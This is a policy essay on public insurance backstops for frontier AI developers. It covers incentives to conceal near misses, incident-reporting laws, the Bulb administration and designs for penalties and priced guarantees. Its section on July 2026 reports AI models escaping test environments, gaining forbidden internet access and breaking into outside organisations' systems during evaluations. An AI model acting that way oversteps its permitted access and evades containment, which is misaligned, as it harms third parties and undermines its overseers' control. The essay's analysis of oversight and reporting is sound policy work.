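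The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI had raised roughly $60 billion from investors, about 200 times its reported $300 million of insurance. That investor money would easily cover a settlement the size of Anthropic's. But in the worked example, a disaster causes $1 trillion of damage, so the whole $60 billion would pay victims six cents per dollar lost. OpenAI also needs the money for computing, and a disaster would make it hard to raise more.

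A captive cannot solve this problem alone because its money comes from the developer. It could buy reinsurance, but reinsurers have the same concern as other insurers. Kevin Kalinich, who works on emerging risks at the insurance broker Aon, told the *Financial Times* that the industry could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused many connected losses at once, according to Asianet Newsable.

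Self-insurance reduces moral hazard only for losses that the developer can afford, and no outside insurer checks the developer's safety work. Exclusion would therefore do most to encourage care about medium-sized accidents, which a backstop isn't meant to cover.

### Why a developer might hide a near miss

Hiding risks is much easier for a developer than moving offshore. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as a model escaping from a test environment without damaging anything. Officials would want to hear about near misses because they can reveal weaknesses before a disaster happens. But a developer has a reason to hide them if reporting one also counts as evidence that it broke its safety conditions, because it could then lose its backstop coverage.

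Suppose cover is worth $2 billion a year to a developer, and reporting a near miss raises its chance of losing a year's cover by ten percentage points. Reporting then has an expected cost of $200 million. If the penalty for hiding the near miss is $1 billion and the chance of detection is *p*, hiding it has an expected cost of *p* × $1 billion, which is less than the cost of reporting when *p* is below 20%.

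The result depends heavily on how long exclusion lasts. If the developer expected to lose cover for five years, reporting would cost it $1 billion, and it would do better to stay silent unless detection was certain. Officials could also withdraw a year's cover from any developer caught hiding an incident. Being caught would then cost $3 billion, and a developer that expected to lose cover for only one year after reporting would report if it thought the chance of detection was above about 7%.

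These figures depend on the developer believing the threat of exclusion. If it thought officials would back down nine times out of ten, reporting would cost it only $20 million, and a $1 billion fine would deter silence at any chance of detection above 2%. A dominant developer that feels safe from exclusion therefore loses little by reporting its problems. A state that makes its threat more believable also gives the developer more reason to hide problems, so the state needs better inspections or larger fines for concealment.

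Fining a company for concealing problems doesn't make it look for them. Finding a near miss may require staff to read thousands of test records, and a developer that never reads them has no findings to conceal. If reporting a problem brings heavy penalties, managers may decide to spend less on searching, and inspectors would struggle to prove that they had done so.

### What the law requires developers to report

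California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois has also passed a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the EU, developers of models with "systemic risk" must track and report serious incidents (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

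The table below compares three of these laws with the example. California's deadlines come from the text on CounselStack and its maximum fine from Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives New York's terms. The last column shows how likely detection would have to be for the maximum fine to outweigh the $200 million cost of reporting.

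| Law | Deadline for a report | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Fine too small even if detection is certain |
| New York (from 2027) | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Fine too small even if detection is certain |
| European Union | Without undue delay | 3% of yearly sales | About 10% for Anthropic |

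The EU figure assumes that Anthropic's sales continue at their third-quarter rate of $17 billion, which would make the maximum fine about $2 billion. The American fines would need to be at least 67 times larger to deter concealment in the example. The existing fines might still have some effect, because a developer caught breaking the law would also have to answer to its customers and investors.

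Most near misses fall outside the American reporting laws. In California, loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and New York uses the same test (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). These laws therefore let a developer keep quiet about many of the events that a backstop's managers would most want to know about.

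Both states keep the reports out of their public records, and California will publish only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027 (McGuireWoods 2025). This protects developers from bad publicity. But Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California may share reports with the federal government, which would presumably run any American backstop. A developer might therefore worry that a report it filed with California would be used to deny it coverage.

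### What followed two disclosures in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on July 16 that it had suffered a break-in. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on July 20 and disclosed this the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that one of the company's teams had seen models gain forbidden internet access in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

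Anthropic then searched the records from 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, and published them on July 30. Two of the three affected organisations told Anthropic they had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

OpenAI had little to gain from silence, because Hugging Face already knew about the break-in and might have traced it to OpenAI. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence that a developer may report an incident that others would probably have missed. That evidence is still limited, because an outside company had helped run the evaluations and could have revealed the incidents itself, and OpenAI's announcement had made it likely that people would ask other developers about their own tests. Neither company risked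 losing a public backstop by disclosing.

Both disclosures fell outside the American reporting laws. California's law did not cover the OpenAI hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

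European officials had started talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by July 31. They later found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It may lack the power to punish them, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

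Other developers may conclude that disclosing incidents brings trouble. If disclosure raised Anthropic's chance of the maximum EU fine by ten percentage points, its expected cost would be about $200 million, the same as in the example. The EU has also shown no public sign so far of treating Anthropic better for having found the incidents through its own search. However, ignoring the break-ins would have been poor regulation, and a company caught hiding them would probably have faced a tougher investigation.

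Aviation offers one way to reduce this conflict. CSIS wants the federal government to build an AI incident database modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. Removing names would do little to protect AI developers, because only a few companies build frontier models and the details would often identify them. A promise not to count a prompt report as grounds for exclusion could work better, because it would remove most of the $200 million cost of reporting in the example.

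### Cover that hides risk

The case against exclusion rests on the assumption that a developer inside the backstop would be easier to watch. That depends on whether anyone checks what the developer reports. CSIS points to cyber insurance, which matured over about 20 years without developing a good way to verify customers' security. Insurers could charge riskier customers more but did little to reduce the risk. They now face a similar problem with AI, because they cannot see which models their customers use or whether the safety controls customers describe exist.

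A backstop with weak conditions could repeat this on a larger scale. The developer would fill in forms and pay its fee, and customers might take its cover as proof that the government had found its models safe. Although the developer would have no reason to hide a near miss, it would have little reason to look for one. An excluded developer would at least lose this apparent approval, because its customers, lenders and suppliers would know that it had no public cover, and some would ask why it had been excluded.

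The state has to compare what it would learn from a covered developer with what it could still learn from an excluded one. The difference is large if inspection rights exist only in the insurance contract, because they end when the cover does. It is much smaller if a law gives the state those rights over every developer. The EU can already demand information about a model and test it directly, with access to its source code if necessary, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. These powers don't depend on whether the developer is insured.

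## How a state could make exclusion believable

In the worked example, refusing to rescue the developer would cost the state $400 billion in disruption, while a rescue would cost $250 billion, so the developer ignored the threat of exclusion. A state could change those figures before any disaster, give up control of the decision, or choose a penalty it would be less reluctant to impose. It could also accept that it will rescue the developer and charge for this in advance.

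### Making refusal cheaper

If the state cut the cost of disruption from $400 billion to $200 billion, refusing a rescue would cost less than providing one, and a developer that could work this out would take care. Society would pay $3 billion a year for that care and face a 1% chance each year of losing $1.2 trillion, for an average cost of $15 billion a year. The average is $22 billion when everyone expects a rescue, so the state's preparations would be worthwhile if they cost less than $7 billion a year.

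However, $150 billion of the rescue's cost comes from the future carelessness it encourages, which later governments would have to deal with. A minister who ignored that part would compare $200 billion of disruption with a $100 billion rescue and choose the rescue. To convince a developer that expects ministers to be this short-sighted, the state would have to bring the disruption below $100 billion. In the earlier switching example, customers would then have to finish moving within 40 days instead of 100.

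Customers can switch faster if they already use a second supplier. A hospital might send a tenth of its scans to another developer's model every week, so that its staff know how that model behaves and its engineers would only have to increase the volume in a switch. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, partly because it had relied on one model. Managers are likely to cut a second contract because it costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a law would probably have to require one for essential services. The state could also pay for priority access to computing power, which rivals would need to serve the new customers.

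Regular drills would show whether these plans work. If the state published results showing that most hospitals had switched within a week, the developer would learn that the state could now exclude it without much disruption. Poor results would suggest that exclusion would still be disruptive, which gives officials a reason to make the drills easy.

Some customers will not be able to switch in time, so the state also needs the power to keep a failed developer's models running under new control. Ordinary bankruptcy exists mainly to settle debts, but a special procedure could put hospitals and other essential users first. The administrator in charge would need a current copy of the model weights, the software that runs them, the right to continue the developer's data centre contracts, enough money to keep key engineers, and a public loan. Someone other than the developer would also have to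 hold the weights, since the developer might refuse to cooperate.

### How Britain kept Bulb running

Britain used a power of this kind in November 2021 on Bulb, a company that bought gas and electricity on wholesale markets and sold them to 1.5 million customers. A price cap limited what Bulb could charge. Bulb's chief executive, Hayden Wood, told MPs that the cap assumed a gas price of about 70 pence per therm when the real price was about 400 pence (Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2022).

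When a British energy supplier fails, the regulator usually moves its customers to another one, as it did for most of the 29 suppliers that failed between July 2021 and May 2022. But when Bulb failed, officials doubted that the market could absorb more than a million households at once, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023). They used a 2011 law under which a court appoints administrators who must put supplying customers ahead of getting the best result for creditors. Between 2018 and 2020, officials had rehearsed the failure of a large supplier and written a handbook with templates for the court application and the funding agreement.

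The administrators ran Bulb for 13 months, and its service stayed normal. The shareholders lost everything. Wood told the committee that the energy department had earlier rejected Bulb's proposal for a private sale with public support, which he said would have saved taxpayers money. Having a way to keep the service running probably made it easier for the department to refuse. Wood kept his £250,000 salary because the administrators asked him to stay, which angered several MPs. A state that took over an AI developer might also need some of the managers it wanted to punish.

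In January 2023 the administrators expected public funding to total £3.02 billion, or about £2,000 per customer. This included £1.09 billion to run Bulb, £1.22 billion to complete its sale to a rival, Octopus Energy, and £0.71 billion to buy energy after the sale. Octopus Energy's *UK gov profit bulb bailout* reports that the company made its last repayment on September 30, 2024, and that the government gained £1.28 billion because energy prices had fallen. Octopus has an interest in making the deal look good, but repayment is consistent with the accounts of the energy department, DESNZ, which valued the money due from Bulb at £2.9 billion in March 2024 and at nothing a year later.

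The government was lucky to make a profit. It had told the administrators to buy most energy a day ahead, although the regulator advised fixing at least some prices earlier and the handbook didn't cover this. In November 2022 official forecasters still expected the public funding to reach £6.49 billion. A state that keeps a failed company running takes on the company's business risks. Suppose an AI developer had been breaking even on sales of $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic's level in late 2026. If it then lost a third of its revenue and its costs stayed the same, the state would have to provide almost $6 billion a quarter.

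Selling Bulb was harder than running it. The administrators' advisers approached 77 possible buyers, but only Octopus made a final offer. The sale raised the six largest suppliers' share of the household market from about 83% to almost 88%. Bulb had only about 5% of the market, whereas the three largest AI providers have an average share of 27%. If one of them bought another's business, the buyer would be much harder to exclude later.

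Bulb had also harmed nobody, and its gas and electricity were the same as everyone else's. After a disaster caused by an AI model, the administrator might have nothing safe to run. A power to keep models running is most useful when a developer runs out of money or when only one of its models is at fault. In other cases, customers would need a second supplier.

### Paying victims but not the developer

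A state could create a fund that pays accident victims directly and then claims the money from the developer. British car insurance works similarly. If a driver breaks the conditions of a policy, the insurer often still has to pay the people the driver injured, but can then demand the money back from the driver.

The worked example counted only disruption, at $400 billion, as the cost of refusing a rescue. Suppose that anger over unpaid victims would cost ministers the equivalent of another $150 billion, bringing the total to $550 billion. A victims' fund would remove the extra $150 billion, and its payments would not affect the choice because they would be the same whether the state refused or rescued. But refusing would still cost $400 billion, so the state would still choose the $250 billion rescue.

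The fund matters more if the state has also prepared replacements for the developer's models. If those replacements reduced the cost of disruption to $200 billion, refusing a rescue would cost $350 billion without the fund and $200 billion with it. The fund would then determine whether the state rescued the developer or refused.

Compensating victims does not help customers who need a working model, or the developer's lenders, suppliers and staff, so these groups would still ask for a rescue. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress set up a fund for victims and their families, who gave up the right to sue the airlines if they accepted payment. The same law gave the airlines $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, because paying victims did not replace the business the airlines had lost.

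A victims' fund would also give the state a quiet way to rescue the developer. After paying the victims, the state would probably be the developer's largest creditor, and it could save the company by forgiving the debt, without spending any more money. A law could forbid the state to forgive the debt while the old owners still held shares.

### Pledges in Congress

On October 29, 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, with 11 other Democrats, introduced a House resolution against bailing out AI companies. The text Casar submitted opposes emergency Federal Reserve loans, share purchases, debt guarantees and any other federal money to rescue insolvent AI firms, or financial firms that fail because of their exposure to AI. These companies would go through ordinary bankruptcy or the existing procedures for failed financial firms.

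The resolution only expresses the opinion of the House. Luckey (2026) explains in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* that it would not change the laws on financial assistance and bankruptcy. Shortly before the November elections, Casar wanted a vote early in the next Congress if Democrats won the House. Even if the resolution passed, a later House could approve a rescue by an ordinary vote.

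According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026), the resolution calls for spending on jobs, unemployment insurance and housing instead of a rescue, and for protecting people's pensions. It also supports automatic stabilisers, which are payments that begin without a new vote when the economy shrinks. Such measures could make it easier to refuse a rescue by limiting the harm to households, but Congress would have to pass and fund them.

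One part of the resolution might even get in the way, because it opposes special assistance meant to sustain the operations of insolvent AI firms. Its supporters might accept a public loan to an administrator, since the owners would get nothing, but the wording could be read to rule out what Britain did with Bulb. A binding version would need a clear exception for keeping essential services running after the owners have lost their shares.

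Senator Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, wrote on November 19 that "No AI company is too big to fail" and that there would be no taxpayer-funded bailout. He planned to introduce a resolution against AI bailouts when Congress returned, and would be the first senator to do so, according to Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). He does not appear to have introduced it by early December. Like Sacks's statement in 2025, the pledge is mainly about companies that lose money on bad investments. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California, so Schiff would be under unusually strong pressure to break the pledge.

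Pledges like these do not reduce disruption, but they can make a rescue more embarrassing for the politicians who made them. In the worked example, ministers would have to value avoiding that embarrassment at more than $150 billion. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, give some reason to think the political damage would be serious, arguing that Barack Obama's administration was hampered by the belief that it had rescued bankers and abandoned everyone else. The Revolving Door Project, for which they write, wants Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstance (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). But a developer is least likely to believe a promise that applies even in a disaster where refusing a rescue would be ruinous.

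Congress has also changed its mind quickly under pressure. On September 29, 2008, the House voted down the $700 billion financial rescue plan, partly because it was very unpopular with voters. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 7% that day. The House passed a revised plan four days later.

### The EU's no-bailout clause

A constitution or treaty is harder to change than a resolution. Under the EU's treaties, neither the EU nor its members may be liable for, or take on, another member government's debts. This rule was meant to make governments borrow carefully once they shared a currency, and every member state must agree to change it.

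Investors seem to have doubted the EU's no-bailout rule from the start. For several years before 2008, they lent to Greece at interest rates less than half a percentage point above Germany's, although Greece had much more debt relative to its economy. They may have expected a rescue, or simply thought Greece would never need one.

In May 2010 Greece could no longer borrow at affordable rates. Other euro countries agreed to lend it €80 billion, and the International Monetary Fund added €30 billion. The lenders feared that a Greek default would bring down banks in France and Germany and spread to other indebted countries. They argued that lending to Greece was different from taking on its debts. In 2012 the EU's highest court accepted similar reasoning in a case about the permanent rescue fund. It ruled that members may help a government that remains responsible for its own debts and accepts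 conditions that encourage sound budgets.

The clause did not prevent the rescue, but it probably affected the terms. Greece received loans with harsh conditions instead of a gift. Private investors whose bonds came due in the first two years got all their money back, partly from the rescue loans. In 2012, private investors who still held Greek bonds gave up more than half the face value of about €200 billion of debt.

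A law against rescuing AI developers might work the same way. Ministers who wanted to save a developer would look for help that the law allowed, and their lawyers would advise them to make it look as little like a gift as possible. In the worked example, this could be enough if the terms reliably took more than 60% of the owners' stake. The American limits on emergency lending are weaker in this respect because Congress could still offer generous terms.

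### Taking the decision away from ministers

A state could let an independent official decide whether to exclude a developer, much as governments let central banks set interest rates. If the official's only duty were to protect the backstop's money, the official would consider the $100 billion saved by refusing a rescue but not the $400 billion of disruption. The developer would then have good reason to believe the threat of exclusion.

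Few legislatures would accept an official who had to ignore the damage from a developer's failure, especially if several developers failed at once. They would keep the power to overrule the official, much as the Swiss government set aside the plan for winding up Credit Suisse, or to help the developer through another agency. A dominant developer would concentrate its lobbying on whoever could overrule the official.

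An automatic trigger goes further by ending cover without a decision by officials. For instance, cover might end 30 days after a developer missed a required safety test unless Congress voted to restore it. The company's supporters would then have to win a public vote quickly, whereas now its opponents have to persuade officials to act. The trigger can work even if it might be stopped, because the developer in the example takes care as long as it puts the chance of a rescue below 40%.

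The trigger has to depend on something officials cannot easily reinterpret. Medicare's automatic exclusion failed with Pfizer because prosecutors could choose which company to charge. A missed deadline is harder to dispute than a finding that a developer was careless, but it reveals less about how safe the models are. A developer could meet every deadline with tests it had designed so that its models would pass.

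The state could also write the trigger into private contracts. It could require a developer to raise part of its money from bonds that lose their value if an independent inspector certifies a serious breach. The bondholders would lose money without a minister having to decide, and they would have a reason to watch the developer's safety work and charge it more interest if it is careless. Bonds of this type absorbed losses at Credit Suisse. A court later ruled that the regulator had cancelled them unlawfully, which shows how exactly the contract has to define the event.

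### Why a smaller penalty may deter more

How much a penalty deters a developer depends on the size of the penalty and the chance that the state will impose it. Full exclusion without a rescue would cost the owners in the worked example $500 billion. If they think there is only a 10% chance that the state will go through with it, taking care saves them an average of $500 million a year, far less than the $3 billion it costs.

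The table compares this with four smaller penalties, using invented figures. The third column gives the chance that the state imposes each penalty that applies after a disaster. For the surcharge and the delay, it gives the chance each year that inspectors catch a careless developer.

| Penalty | Loss to the owners | Chance of the penalty | Yearly saving from taking care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion after a disaster | $500 billion | 10% | $0.5 billion |
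| Loss of 70% of the owners' stake after a disaster | $350 billion | 90% | $3.15 billion |
| Developer pays the first $100 billion of damage | $100 billion | 90% | $0.9 billion |
| Surcharge on the yearly fee for cover | $4 billion | 80% | $3.2 billion |
| Delay to a new model | $8 billion | 50% | $4 billion |

Taking 70% of the owners' stake deters more than full exclusion because the company stays open, so the state has little reason not to impose the penalty. The developer could agree to this when it joined the backstop by giving the state warrants, which are rights to receive new shares. The warrants would take effect only if a breach of the safety conditions led to a disaster. Agreeing in advance would also avoid a legal dispute like the one over the government's stake in AIG. But the state would then own most of a company it was supposed to regulate, so it should commit to a date for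 selling the shares.

Making the developer pay the first $100 billion would not be enough by itself, but it has the advantage of also applying to smaller accidents, which happen more often. If care also cut the yearly chance of a $25 billion accident from 20% to 10%, the developer would save another $2.5 billion a year on average, bringing the total to $3.4 billion. The state would have to check that the developer could pay, for example by requiring it to keep some of the money in a separate account.

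A surcharge raises money without interrupting anyone's service, so officials can impose it repeatedly. But a rich developer might treat it as an ordinary business expense, especially if inspectors rarely find breaches.

The state can also exclude one model and keep covering the rest. This is easiest before the model's release, when no hospital or agency depends on it. The developer loses sales while it fixes the problem, and customers go on using the older models. The timing of inspections is therefore important, because an inspector who finds a fault a week before release can recommend a delay, but acting on the same finding a year later might mean closing a service that millions of people use. Officials would still find it hard to hold back a model that was well ahead of its rivals if the armed forces wanted it, as the continued use of Mythos suggests.

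To avoid encouraging concealment, the state could reduce a surcharge or shorten a delay for a developer that reported the problem itself.

### Charging for a rescue in advance

Trout argues instead that if the government will rescue an essential industry whatever it says beforehand, it is already insuring that industry and should charge for the insurance. A fee that fell when a developer took more care would give the developer a reason to be careful without any threat of exclusion.

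The fee has to reflect the harm to everyone, because a fee that covered only the state's own spending would give the developer too little reason to be careful. The $100 billion spent on a rescue averages $2 billion a year if the developer is careless and $1 billion if it is careful, so care would lower that fee by only $1 billion a year. A fee based on the full $1.1 trillion loss would be $22 billion a year for a careless developer and $11 billion for a careful one, a difference of $11 billion. Trout takes this broader approach and compares the fee to a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm its activities do to others.

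The most serious objection is that nobody knows the right fee. Insurers price car insurance using data from millions of accidents, but the disasters a backstop would cover have never happened. If experts' estimates of the yearly risk ranged from 0.1% to 10%, the fee in the example could be from $1.1 billion to $110 billion. The higher figure is more than Anthropic's yearly sales at its late 2026 rate.

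In Trout's survey of experts, most of the estimates would come from people outside the industry. Developers would have to take part before they could train a new frontier model. They could report how dangerous they thought the model was without revealing technical secrets, and would learn from the government's questions which risks they had to reduce to lower their fees.

The survey's scoring rule rewards honest answers, but honest experts can all be wrong, and disasters are too rare to test their estimates. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even if the experts' average estimate was wrong, the fee could still influence behaviour, provided that estimate fell when a developer became more careful. In the example, care cuts the true risk by one percentage point. The experts' estimate would have to fall by about 0.3 points for the developer to save more than the $3 billion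 that care costs. The experts would therefore have to notice at least some of the safety work that inspectors find difficult to judge.

Politics could also distort the price. From 1996 to 2006, most American banks paid nothing for deposit insurance because the insurance fund had reached its target size and the law at the time limited what regulators could charge. Most banks that took more risks in those years did not pay more. A fund for AI disasters might go decades without a claim, and developers would say it had grown large enough.

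Another objection is that a formal promise would make the guarantee larger. In the example, a developer that puts the chance of a rescue at 30% takes care. If the state then sold it guaranteed cover at a badly calculated price, the developer might stop taking care. Lenders would also charge it less interest, which would help it grow and make it harder to exclude. The objection is much weaker if the developer already thinks a rescue is almost certain, as Trout assumes, because the promise then adds little and the state at least collects a fee.

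A state can tax a company without promising to rescue it. Britain has taxed large banks' debts since 2011, partly because of the risks banks pose to the rest of the economy, and paying the tax gives a bank no right to a rescue. AI developers that paid a similar tax would probably argue after a disaster that they had earned some help, so the law would need to say what the money was for.

A state could limit the promise by adapting the EU's fund for failing banks, into which banks paid about €80 billion in advance. Before that fund can absorb a failing bank's losses, the bank's shareholders and creditors must normally bear losses equal to at least 8% of its liabilities. An AI fund could set a stricter order, paying victims immediately but financing an administrator to run essential models only after the developer's owners had lost their shares.
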